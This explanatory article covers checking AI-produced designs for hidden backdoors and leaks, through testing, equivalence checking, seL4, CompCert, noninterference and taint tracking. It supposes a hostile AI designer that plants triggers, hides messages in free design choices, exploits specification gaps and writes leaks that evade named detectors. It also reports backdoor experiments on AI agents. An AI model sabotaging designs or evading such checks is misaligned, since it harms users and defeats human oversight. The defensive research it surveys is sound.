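# Checking AI-produced plans and designs for hidden malicious content: formal verification, compression arguments and interactive proofs

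## The problem of checking a design from a designer you do not trust

Engineers check designs before building them by reading drawings, running programs on test inputs and, for some chips and some aircraft software, proving mathematically that the design meets its requirements. Most of these methods were developed for designers who make mistakes but want the design to work. Computer security also deals with designers who may have other aims as well. For example, a chip maker that buys a circuit block from an outside supplier has to consider that the block may contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious function hidden among the legitimate ones.

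AI systems that write programs and draw up plans bring this problem to far more people. A user asks for a design, the system returns one that is too long to read or too strange to follow, and the user must still decide whether to build or run it. The untrusted designer here is the AI system, which may have aims other than the user's. The usual assumption is deliberately pessimistic in that it treats the designer as capable, possibly hostile, and better at the subject than anyone who checks its work. The checker, which is a person or a small program that people understand, is assumed to be weaker but trustworthy. These assumptions are useful even if current systems are not hostile, because a check that works against a hostile designer also works against a careless one, though the reverse doesn't hold.

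### How much of the designing AI already does

In April 2026 Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers review that code, as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* notes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Both numbers come from companies that sell AI systems. The share is lower outside the AI companies. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), put it at about 29 percent of Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub in the United States.

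Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude generates it. The company already has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. It estimates that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and missed the rest.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a single large delivery of AI-written code. Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from one programming language (Zig) into another (Rust). He wrote Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it. The original had 535,496 lines. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer directing up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and at its peak the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The change Sumner merged added over a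 million lines. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read it, more than a year of full-time work.

Sumner asks in his own account how anyone reviews a change of that size. He relied on a large test suite, had two further copies of Claude criticise each piece of code, and repaired the process whenever something went wrong. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found 563 file names from the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

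### Mistakes, hidden functions and hidden messages

The translated Bun passed more than a million test assertions on each of three operating systems, yet it still introduced 19 known regressions, or failures in things that had worked before. Sumner's team has fixed them all. One source of trouble was a pair of commands that look alike in the two languages. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in the debugging version. If that code did necessary work, the released program silently skipped it. A saboteur would want a flaw that stays hidden on the developer's machine and causes failures elsewhere, but this one was unintentional.

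A deliberately hidden function may look much like an honest mistake on the page, but it differs in where it is placed. Honest mistakes occur more or less by chance or where the work is difficult, so checking many places finds many of them. A hostile designer can work out where the checker will look and put the function somewhere else. Paul Christiano's 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* gives the example of a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but might also happen to be a destructive AI.

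The same essay raises a different danger, that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might contain an encoded threat that tricks its reader into giving the AI more influence. Such a design does nothing wrong when somebody runs it. The harm comes from the message's effect on a later reader, who could be a person or another AI system, so watching what the design does, however thoroughly, won't reveal the message.

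### Whether an AI has done this outside a test

Researchers have built hidden functions into AI systems. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model made an AI agent carry out an attacker's command when a particular condition appeared, such as a certain date. Without that condition, the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the method.

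A team at Binghamton University did something similar with a robot's planning model, as Popular Science reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. When the letters "CF" followed a request to cut an apple, the model returned a six-step plan that ended with cutting a hand (a plastic one, in the demonstration). Anyone who read the plan would have noticed. In both experiments, people tampered with the AI system to plant the function, so neither is much evidence about whether an AI would do such a thing of its own accord.

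The closest thing to a real case is a GitHub complaint from May 2026. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had put the same block of disguised JavaScript into three source files during an ordinary session. The blog post *When the Model Turns Hostile* (2026) accepts the report and argues that the block could only have come from the model, because no other session log on the machine contained it. This reasoning is weak because a session log can include what the model read as well as what it wrote, and the post itself says the model read at least one of the files before writing it back. A file that already contained the malware could have left the same trace in the log.

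A known human attacker could also be responsible. The block contained the name `_$_1e42`, which OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such attacks, lists as the decoder function of the PolinRider malware. A search for that name in April 2026 found 1,323 GitHub repositories, and by July OpenSourceMalware had confirmed 4,367 infected repositories. The security company Wiz attributes the campaign to an actor linked to North Korea and says it appends hidden code to configuration files such as `postcss.config.mjs`. One of the user's three files had that name. Coding Eagles, a small software firm that found PolinRider in its own files in June, traced it to a package it had installed. The firm's AI coding agent had then spread it.

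An infected machine therefore looks like a better explanation of the Codex report than a hostile model, though matching names and file types don't prove it. So far there seems to be no verified case, outside tests, of an AI system hiding a malicious function in a design that somebody asked it for. But a real case could go unnoticed, because reports are scattered across bug trackers and company blogs, and a well-hidden function would not have been reported at all.

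### A lock that opens for one extra code

A small example makes the problem precise. A circuit controls a door. Its input is a code of 128 bits, that is, 128 zeros and ones read from a card, and its output is a single bit, 1 for "open". The user hands an AI system a list L of enrolled codes and asks for a circuit that opens the door for them. The user has in mind a function f with

f(x) = 1 exactly when x is in L.

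The circuit that comes back computes a slightly different function:

g(x) = 1 exactly when x is in L or x = k,

where k is one further code that only the designer knows. The extra code is the trigger, the rare input or condition that activates a hidden function. The payload is what the function does once active, and here it opens the door. A trigger and payload that somebody has deliberately placed in a program, circuit or learned model make up a backdoor.

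This circuit needs at most 128 inverters and 127 two-input AND gates to recognise k, plus one OR gate to join the result to the legitimate output. That is at most 256 gates in a chip that may have millions.

Whether g meets the user's requirements depends on the specification, the precise statement of what a design must do and sometimes of what it must not do. If the user wrote "the door opens for every code on the list", g is a valid design, which means that it meets its specification, whether or not it is safe. If the user wrote "the door opens for every code on the list and for no other", g breaks the specification, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input, would have to fail. People easily leave out words like "and for no other", because they ask for what they want and rarely think to list everything they want to rule out.

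### Why testing does not find the trigger

There are 2^128 possible codes, about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester checking a billion random codes every second would get through about 3.2 × 10^18 in a century, and the probability that k was among them is about 1 in 10^20. A million such testers would raise the probability to about 1 in 10^14.

Real test campaigns are far smaller than the imaginary one. After the translation of Bun, Sumner's team set up a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, and by July it had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times. This led to around 15 proposed fixes, so fuzzing was well worthwhile against ordinary bugs. But trying 100 billion random codes on the lock would find k with a probability of only about 3 in 10^28.

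The fuzzer Sumner describes improves on blind guessing by recording which parts of the program each input reaches and varying the inputs that reach something new. Suppose the lock were a program that compared the card with k one byte at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. Each correct byte would then reach a new part of the program, and a fuzzer that worked through the 16 bytes in order would need at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. But a designer who knows how fuzzers work can make the program compare all 128 bits in one step. The fuzzer would then have to guess the entire code with no hint that any part of it was right.

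After N random tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This bound is useful for ordinary bugs and ordinary users, but it does not rule out a backdoor. It holds even for the lock, which fails on only about 3 in 10^39 random cards, because the person who holds k does not pick a card at random. Testing estimates how often a design fails under the conditions the tester samples, while whoever built the backdoor decides when the trigger appears.

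### Why a weaker checker has a chance

For many problems, the checker can be less capable than the designer, because recognising a good answer takes much less work than finding one. Without that difference, checking an untrusted design would be hopeless. Formal proofs are the standard example. As a reader's comment under Christiano's essay calculates, checking a proof of n bits takes a number of steps proportional to n, while finding one by trying every string of up to n bits takes on the order of n × 2^n steps. For a tiny proof of 1,000 bits, that is about a thousand steps to check and about 10^304 to find. Mathematicians don't search by brute force, and a capable AI wouldn't either, but the checker needs none of the cleverness that went into the search.

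If somebody produces the code k, a single test shows that the lock's circuit has a backdoor. But the claim that there is no backdoor covers all 2^128 codes, so a few tests give it little support. The user should therefore ask the designer to supply, along with the circuit, a proof that no code outside the list opens the door. A simple program should be able to check each step of the proof. Finding the proof may be hard, but that is the designer's job. If the designer doesn't supply one, the user has learned little about the circuit and can still decline to build it.

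### Three questions about one design

A user who has the lock, or Bun's million lines of code, can ask whether the design does what was asked, whether it does anything else, and why the designer chose it over other valid designs. People tend to group these questions under the word "safe", but each needs different evidence.

Tests are fairly good evidence that a design does what was asked, at least on ordinary inputs. Sumner's million assertions are evidence of this kind, but their results would hardly have changed if Bun had also contained a function that ran only on one secret input.

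To check whether the design does anything more than it should, the user must first define what counts as unwanted behavior. Some of this is easy to define for the door, such as opening for a code that isn't on the list. But a circuit could also open and close the door correctly while leaking the enrolled codes through small variations in its power consumption, which a specification of the door's behavior wouldn't cover. For a factory or a medical treatment, nobody can list everything the design must not do.

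The question of why the designer chose this design remains open even if the other two are answered perfectly. Suppose the specification is strict and a proof shows that the lock opens for exactly the enrolled codes. A vast number of circuits still compute that function. For example, swapping the two inputs of an AND gate does not change its output. A circuit with 1,000 such gates gives the designer 1,000 free yes-or-no choices, enough to encode 125 characters of plain text in the order of the wires. All 2^1000 variants are valid, and a proof of correctness applies equally to each.

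A hostile designer can also do harm without sending a message. If many drugs would meet the stated requirements for a cure, it can pick the one that does the most damage in some respect the requirements left out. Another comment under Christiano's essay describes the danger as a correct answer with its other "degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Christiano, who pictures the AI as a hostile genie in a bottle, wanted to remove those degrees of freedom, so that the genie could give a valid answer or none but could not choose among valid answers.

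## Proving that a design matches its specification

Formal verification can settle a claim about every possible input, which testing could not do for the door lock. Someone first builds a mathematical model of the design. A circuit's model is little more than its list of gates, but a program's model needs a formal semantics, a set of rules that fix what each statement in the programming language does. Someone then writes the specification in the same mathematical terms. Software uses the model and the specification to generate proof obligations, statements that must all be true if the design meets its specification. Next, an automatic solver tries to settle each obligation, or a person or an AI system writes a proof and a proof checker goes through it line by line. The result is a proof, a counterexample (an input on which the design fails), or no answer in the time allowed.

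Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, give a fragment of the C language that is small enough to follow by eye:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

Suppose a program divides by y when x < y and by x otherwise, and its specification is that it never divides by zero. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take both branches without an error. Proving that the program meets the specification requires showing that y is never 0 when x < y and that x is never 0 when x ≥ y. The pair x = −1, y = 0 breaks the first condition, and x = 0, y = −1 breaks the second. If the programmer adds a check at the top that lets only positive numbers through, both conditions hold because a positive number isn't zero. This one-line proof covers all of the roughly 4.6 × 10^18 pairs of positive 32-bit integers.

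### Finding the extra code in the lock

Chip designers routinely use equivalence checking, a form of verification that compares a design with a reference design the user already trusts. For the lock, the reference can be a plain, slow circuit that compares the card with each enrolled code in turn. The AI's circuit may be smaller or faster, and the check determines only whether the two circuits' outputs ever differ.

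To find out, the checker connects the same 128 input wires to both circuits and joins their outputs with an exclusive-or gate (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Engineers call the combination a miter. With f for the reference and g for the AI's circuit, its output is

m(x) = f(x) XOR g(x).

A satisfiability solver, which looks for an input that makes a logical formula true, then searches for an x with m(x) = 1. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the circuits agree on all 2^128 codes. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample.

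In the simplest version of the backdoored lock, the AI copied the reference and added gates that detect k. The outputs can differ only if f(x) is 0 and the extra gates output 1. Those gates are a chain of ANDs, and an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The solver can therefore work backwards along the chain and determine each of the 128 bits without guessing. It returns k, which random testing had almost no chance of finding.

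A hostile designer would make this harder. The extra gates could put the card's code through a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert, and compare the result with a stored value. The solver would then have to invert the function, and no known method solves every satisfiability problem quickly. But if the solver runs for a week without an answer, it hasn't proved that the circuit matches its specification. A user who insists on a proof will reject the circuit, so this trick works only on users who treat "no counterexample found" as a pass.

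Google has had to check at least one circuit change proposed by an AI system. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automated evaluators score them, rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, to remove unnecessary bits. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly. The announcement doesn't name the methods. Equivalence checking would be the obvious choice, since the old circuit can serve as the reference, but that is a guess. The edit was small, and Google's ordinary chip-design software found the same saving independently.

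By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon. The update gives no details of how anyone verified the circuit. An engineer reading a counterintuitive circuit is less likely to notice something odd, so catching a hidden flaw depends heavily on whatever check Google ran.

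### What a proof excludes without naming it

A specification can state what a system must do or list what it must not do. Much of practical computer security relies on such lists. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala (2026) describes several attacks in which an outsider gets a system to run the outsider's code. In one, a buffer overflow, user input runs past the end of the memory reserved for it and overwrites whatever comes next. When engineers made the early versions of that attack difficult, attackers turned to return-oriented programming, which combines pieces of the system's own legitimate code into a new program. Anyone with an earlier list of forbidden attacks would have had to add this one.

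Chlipala argues that nobody needs the list. Suppose somebody has proved that a program meets its specification on every input, and the specification forbids at least one behavior, BAD, that a programmer could write in the language. If some input let an intruder run any code he likes, he could use it to run BAD. The program would then break its specification on that input, which contradicts the proof, so no such input exists.

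Even a weak specification can be enough to rule out a takeover. Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. A proof that the service returns the exact sum for every request (a proof of functional correctness) excludes a takeover. So does a proof that it only ever outputs positive numbers, because an intruder in control could make it output zero. Klein and colleagues had already concluded that their proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, excludes code injection, but they relied on a much stronger specification.

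Chlipala's argument is about outside attackers, and it assumes that once they get in they can do anything, including the one thing the specification forbids. A designer who plants a hidden function, however, can read the specification first and choose a payload that it permits.

Suppose the adding service with the weak specification also stores a secret key. The designer writes it to return the correct sum for every request except one particular pair of 128-bit numbers, for which it returns the key plus one. If the key is zero or greater, the key plus one is positive, so the proof succeeds. The exact-sum specification allows only one answer to each request, so the proof fails.

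The designer could even build in the kind of takeover that the argument seems to exclude. When it receives a secret request, the service would treat the rest of the message as a program, run it for a limited number of steps, and output 1 in place of any result that isn't positive. An outsider who knows the secret could then run programs of his choice inside the service, which would still output only positive numbers. The argument seems sound for the bugs Chlipala is worried about, because an accidental buffer overflow wouldn't include such a filter, but a saboteur would add one.

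The same is true of the lock. The specification "The door opens for every code on the list" forbids the door from staying shut for an enrolled code. If the lock were a small computer, that would be enough for Chlipala's argument to apply to an outsider who tries to reprogram it with a specially made card. But the door would still open for k, which is not on the list. A user who distrusts the designer therefore needs a specification that excludes the payload itself, which for the lock means adding "and for no other".

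Chlipala doesn't claim to have solved the wider problem. He expects people to give very capable AI systems so much freedom that no concise specification could cover what they do. He also warns that people overlook whole dimensions of a specification, such as whether a computation's running time leaks secrets.

### Behavior that the specification leaves open

Some gaps in a specification are deliberate. A don't-care condition is an input or state for which the specification leaves the behavior open. Chip designers use them so that their software can pick whichever output makes the circuit smaller. Fern's 2016 dissertation at the University of California, Santa Barbara, *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, showed how to hide a Trojan in don't-care conditions.

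Her smallest example takes four bits of data, a four-bit secret key and a two-bit control signal. Depending on the control signal, it passes the data through, combines it with the key by XOR, or inverts it. The fourth control value has no assigned task. For the data 0110 and the key 1011, the outputs are:

| Control | Required output | Honest circuit | Circuit with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0110 (data) | 0110 | 0110 |
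| 01 | 1101 (data XOR key) | 1101 | 1101 |
| 10 | 1001 (data inverted) | 1001 | 1001 |
| 11 | anything | 0000 | 1011 (the key) |

An equivalence checker has to leave out the last row, so the solver looks only for an input with a control value other than 11 that makes the outputs differ. There is none, so the proof succeeds. Fern ran a commercial checker, Cadence Conformal, once on the source code and once on the finished gates, and it found nothing wrong either time. Trying all 1,024 combinations of inputs wouldn't help, because no output in the last row counts as an error. The Trojan doesn't need a rare trigger either, because the control signal could be 11 half the time without violating the specification.

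Banning don't-care conditions would work but would take up more space on the chip. Fern's first method keeps the harmless ones. For each don't-care bit, it makes two copies of the circuit, one with the bit set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and uses a solver to check whether any input makes their outputs differ. If none does, the bit can't carry information to the outputs and can stay unspecified. If some input does, an attacker could tie the bit to a secret and read the secret from the outputs, so the user should fix the bit's value.

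She tested the method on a cryptographic processor with more than 300,000 gates and 538 don't-care bits. She had already found by hand a way to make it leak the entire secret key. The processor's output doesn't matter until the calculation has finished, and at one intermediate step two don't-care bits make part of that output undefined, so a Trojan could put the key there. The automatic analysis identified the same two bits. It classed 35 bits as definitely dangerous, 272 as possibly dangerous and 231 as safe. The "possibly dangerous" group is large because the solver examined one clock cycle at a time and could start from a state that the chip never reaches. A separate code-analysis tool showed that 39 of the 272 were safe. Setting only the definitely dangerous bits to zero made the processor's main module 0.04 percent larger, compared with 8 percent for setting every don't-care bit in it.

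Most unspecified behavior isn't marked as a don't-care condition. For example, a queue in a chip puts the next item on its output wires when another part asks for it. Hardly anyone would specify what those wires should carry the rest of the time, so a Trojan could use them to carry a secret. To find such gaps, Fern made small changes to a design, such as replacing an AND with an OR, and ran the existing tests again. A change that passes every test but alters a signal an attacker can see points to behavior that nobody has specified or properly tested. On a controller for a serial port, this led her to a class of possible Trojans in bus protocols, the rules that parts of a chip follow to exchange data. The method shows where a Trojan could hide, but somebody still has to specify or test the behavior there.

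A later method looks for the Trojan itself. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, start from pairs (x, C), where x is a signal and C is a condition under which its value should not matter. For the queue, x is the output data and C is "nobody is reading". They then ask a solver whether the formula

C AND (f with x = x0, XOR f with x = x1)

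can be true, where f is the design and x0 and x1 are two values of x. If it can, the signal affects something visible at a time when it should affect nothing.

They tried this on two designs with Trojans that communicated over the bus. One was an adder that received secret data four bits at a time while the bus was idle and stored it in an unused part of a register for the attacker to collect. The other was a serial-port controller that accepted commands from an unauthorized component. The method flagged both designs but not the clean versions, and each analysis took less than nine seconds. The serial-port Trojan increased the design's size from the equivalent of 5,829 gates to 5,836, so a search for unexplained extra circuitry would probably have missed it.

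A simpler version of the method, which looked at one clock cycle at a time, caught the adder's Trojan but failed on the serial port, because that controller stores the bus signals before it acts on them. Both versions can examine only the pairs that somebody supplies, and Fern and colleagues say that the work of identifying those pairs is far from complete. This limit matters more when the designer is a capable AI system, because it can also search the specification for gaps and needs only one that the user has missed.

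### How far the proofs go in seL4 and CompCert

The lock and the adder are toy examples, but larger systems have been verified too. The best-known system with a full proof of functional correctness is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with complete control of the machine. When Klein and colleagues described it, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the instructions of a particular processor. They proved that the C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel does. Between the two is a more detailed specification, translated from a working prototype in the programming language Haskell. The proof shows that each layer refines the one above it, so anything proved about the abstract specification in a suitable logical form also holds for the code. For some processors, an automatic tool has since extended the proof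 to the binary code that the machine runs.

The seL4 project describes the result as C code that behaves as specified "and nothing more". It says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same years, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code. That is a good record, but it comes from the developers themselves, and it concerns mistakes because, as far as anyone knows, no one on the team was trying to get a backdoor past the proof.

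A saboteur would start with the proof's assumptions. Klein and colleagues write of the assumptions behind seL4's proofs, "To attack any of these properties, this is where one would have to look." seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code that are assumed to be correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware works to specification, that nobody has tampered with it, and that devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. One part of the argument concerns how the kernel's own memory accesses pass through the hardware. Readers have to trust that the team identified all the conditions this part needs, because the proof checker can't confirm it. The proof that secrets stay secret doesn't cover leaks through timing.

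So if an AI system delivered a kernel like this with its proof, the proof would still be valid even if those 340 lines contained a backdoor. But a person would have far less to read. A careful reviewer could check a few hundred lines of assembly, a boot sequence and a specification, and Klein and colleagues say the proof removes 7,500 lines of C from the review.

A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, could also hide something by adding a function that appears nowhere in the source. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that rules this out. CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the theorem that, whenever the compiler translates a program without reporting an error, the compiled code's visible behavior is one that the rules of the language allow for the source program. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that safety properties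 proved about the source code therefore also hold for the compiled program.

The phrase "one of" leaves the compiler some choice. For example, C doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so some source programs have several permitted behaviors. A compiler built to choose among them in a way that causes harm or sends a message would still satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't cover parsing the source text, or the assembling and linking that produce the final file. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* describes the assembler and linker as off-the-shelf tools, with a separate program called Valex that rechecks the result. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked for places where an error could still lead to wrong code. They point to the mathematical models of C and of the machine language,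 and to some of the ways CompCert calls algorithms from outside the proof. The risk of errors in the models is hard to avoid, because CompCert's developers had to turn the C standard and the processor manuals into formal rules, and a proof can be correct even if the rules it relies on are wrong.

Independent testing provides some evidence that the proof prevents wrong-code errors. Researchers who tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random programs, spent about six processor-years testing CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. Csmith would not find a deliberate backdoor with a 128-bit trigger, so ruling one out depends on the proof, and only for the part of the compiler that the theorem covers.

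### What Rice and Cohen proved impossible

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. This is one of two old results sometimes taken to show that checking for hidden functions is hopeless.

The lock shows why a perfect backdoor detector is impossible. For any program p, we can write a lock program that first runs p and, if p finishes, opens the door for the code k. If p runs forever, the door never opens. A perfect detector would report a backdoor in this lock exactly when p finishes, so it could be used to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

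Fred Cohen, who did some of the first research on computer viruses, gave a similar argument in the 1980s. Suppose D is a perfect virus detector, and V is a program that runs D on V's own code and spreads only if D classifies V as clean. D is wrong about V in either case, because V spreads if D classifies it as clean and does nothing if D flags it as a virus.

Both results are about a detector that must give the right answer for every program. A user who demands proofs doesn't need such a detector. The checker accepts a design if it comes with a valid proof and refuses it otherwise, so it will refuse some safe designs. Cohen's V is one of them, because V does nothing if the checker refuses it, but the user had no use for V anyway.

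Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the lock's circuit, because a circuit with a fixed number of gates and no memory has finitely many inputs, and trying all of them would settle any question about what it outputs. The check could still take too long, since 2^128 inputs are far too many to try and a solver may not find a shortcut.

The refusals can exclude the best design for a job if nobody can prove it correct. Engineers who want a proof therefore plan for it from the start. Klein and colleagues limited the verification to a single-processor version of seL4, switched off interrupts during most kernel operations and moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, partly because each choice made the proof easier. A user can ask an AI system to accept similar restrictions, and the system has a reason to agree if its goal is to have the design approved.

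In practice, size is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Klein and colleagues considered full verification feasible, but not cheap, for about 10,000 lines of C. The translation of Bun added more than a hundred times as many lines. However, their estimate dates from before AI systems could help write the proofs.

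## Checking what a design leaks

Suppose the lock from the first section has one enrolled code and a full proof that it opens for that code and no other. Suppose also that its program compares a card with the code byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, like the version that a fuzzer could crack in a few thousand guesses. A thief who can time the lock's responses precisely can do the same from outside, because a card with the right first byte is rejected slightly later than a card with a wrong one. He can then find the rest of the code one byte at a time. The proof of functional correctness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only whether the lock opens for the right code, not how long it takes to respond.

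### Comparing two runs

The standard definition of "no leak" is noninterference, which goes back to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains it as a condition on two parties: nothing the first one does can influence what the second one later sees. For a design that handles a secret, the condition is

f(p, s) = f(p, s′) for every p, s and s′,

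where p is the public input, s and s′ are two possible values of the secret, and f is everything an outsider can observe. If the design runs for many steps, both runs get the same public inputs at every step, and the outsider must see the same thing in both.

The definition compares pairs of runs because a single run can't show a leak. One run can prove that a program divides by zero. But if the lock refuses a card after three steps, that could be a leak, or the lock could always take three steps. To find out, we have to compare that run with one that uses the same card and a different enrolled code.

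Most verification software only handles properties of single runs. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) credits Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk with the standard workaround, a 2004 technique called self-composition. The checker builds one large system out of two copies of the design, connects their public inputs, and leaves their secret inputs free to differ. It then tries to prove that the two copies' outputs are always equal, which is a property of a single run of the large system. The construction looks like the miter from the previous section, but both halves are the untrusted design, so the user doesn't need a trusted reference circuit. If response time counts as an output, a solver checking the byte-by-byte lock would soon find a card and two enrolled codes such that the lock refuses the card faster under one code than under the other.

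Doubling a design makes the proof harder. Tan and colleagues adapted two existing verification tools to exploit the fact that the halves are identical. For example, once a tool has ruled out some state of the pair, it can also rule out the state with the halves swapped. They tested ten open-source hardware designs to see whether the time each takes depends on secret data, and proved eight secure within an hour each. One of these, a secure processor with about 1.2 million gates when doubled, took 1.9 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for the faster of the two unmodified tools. For the other two designs, a floating-point multiplier and a divider, they could show only that nothing leaks in the first 15 and 103 clock cycles, respectively.

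All ten designs leak through timing if they accept every input, so the proofs assume restrictions on the inputs. On one small processor, for example, the program cannot contain branch instructions. Someone has to enforce these restrictions when the chip is in use.

### Allowing some leaks and counting the rest

Even a perfect lock fails the noninterference test. When the door opens, the outsider learns that the card's code is enrolled, and two copies of the lock with different enrolled codes will respond differently to some cards. The user therefore has to specify which information the lock may reveal. One way is to compare only pairs of secrets that give the same official answer, and to require that everything else the outsider can observe, including the response time, also matches. The byte-by-byte lock fails this weaker test, and a lock that always takes the same time passes.

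*Granite* (2026) applies a similar idea to processors. Its instruction-set specification lists what each instruction may reveal. The paper proves that if a program passes an automatic check and runs on a processor that meets the specification, no secrets leak at the register-transfer level, where engineers describe a chip by what its registers hold in each clock cycle.

Another approach is to measure how much the program leaks. Suppose the program is deterministic, there are N equally likely secrets, and an outsider can tell n outcomes apart. Before he observes anything, his best guess is right with probability 1/N. For each outcome, he can choose one secret that leads to it and guess that secret whenever he sees the outcome. He is then right for n of the N secrets, so his probability of success is n/N. Observing the outcome has multiplied this probability by n, which is a leak of log2 n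 bits. Shannon's measure of information never gives more than this, and often gives much less.

An accept-or-reject answer has two outcomes, so it leaks at most 1 bit per query. If the answer can also arrive at 256 distinguishable times, there are 512 outcomes and the limit is 9 bits. A hostile designer could get close to that limit by making the lock delay each answer according to a different byte of a secret 128-bit key. Sixteen queries would reveal the whole key, and every answer would still be correct.

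The bound depends only on the number of outcomes, so it holds however cleverly an untrusted designer encodes the secret. If the user makes every answer take the same time and allows ten queries, at most 10 bits leak, and the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key rises from 1 in 2^128 to no more than 1 in 2^118. The bound is much less useful for a program that handles millions of requests or produces long outputs, because the limit is then usually larger than the secret.

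### Following secrets through a chip

When a proof about two copies of a design is impractical, engineers often use taint tracking, which needs only one copy. The tool marks every secret input and works out which other signals the marks reach. If a mark reaches a public output, the design may be leaking a secret.

The rule for passing marks along determines how many false alarms the tool raises. If an AND gate has one secret input and one public input, and the public input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is. A precise rule therefore leaves the output unmarked, but a crude rule marks it whenever either input is marked. Precise rules require more computation. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* that the leading precise tool slowed the simulation of a large processor core by a factor of 144.

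Fan and colleagues' own tool starts with crude rules and refines them only where they cause a false alarm. Across six open-source processor cores, it cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times. They ran 200,000 random test programs per core, all built from instructions whose timing shouldn't depend on data, and the tool raised at most three false alarms on any core and found no real leaks. When they included other instructions, it found real leaks.

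This helps with ordinary bugs, but it may make backdoors harder to find. Suppose a hidden AND gate passes the secret to an output only while a trigger signal is 1. In every test the trigger signal is 0, so a crude rule marks the output and a precise rule doesn't. The crude rule's alarm points to the backdoor, but the refined tool would treat that alarm as false, which is correct for that test run, and adjust the rule to prevent it from recurring.

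Static analysis examines a design's source code without running it, so it can find a leak however rare the trigger is. In *Qihe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried their static taint analysis on 19 designs with known leaks from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware Trojans, and detected the leaks in 15 of them. Their full set of 42 analyses takes only about five minutes and 40 gigabytes of memory on a processor design of 1.8 million lines.

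The four it missed all leaked through control flow. A statement such as "if the secret bit is 1, output 1, otherwise output 0" copies the secret without assigning it to the output, and the tool follows only assignments. A malicious designer who has read the paper would write every leak this way. Chen and colleagues also left out four designs for which nobody had specified where the secrets were and where they must not go. Taint tracking can't help a user who can't specify this.

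*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't require the user to name the secrets. It applies to accelerators (circuits that do one job, such as encryption) whose results should not depend on earlier inputs. The method gives two copies of the same circuit identical inputs from some moment on, but lets the solver choose a different past for each. If a sequence of earlier messages has activated a Trojan in only one copy, the copies will differ. The solver doesn't have to find that sequence, because it can start directly from the state the sequence leads to.

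The method detected all 28 of the Trust-Hub Trojans it was tested on, which were hidden in encryption circuits. It raised no false alarms on the clean AES circuits and two on RSA, which an engineer could resolve by looking at the counterexamples. Each proof took one to three seconds. One of the Trojans waits for four specific messages in a specific order and then leaks parts of the key through the chip's power consumption.

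These are strong results, but the method would miss the extra code k in the lock, because both copies receive the same card and both open. The method covers only Trojans that depend on the past, and Duque Antón and colleagues set aside three Trust-Hub designs whose triggers depend only on the current input. It also works best when an honest design doesn't need to store anything, which rules out most software. In all these tests, the Trojans were public before anyone built the tool, so the detection rates probably overstate how well the tools would do against a designer who builds a Trojan after seeing the tool.

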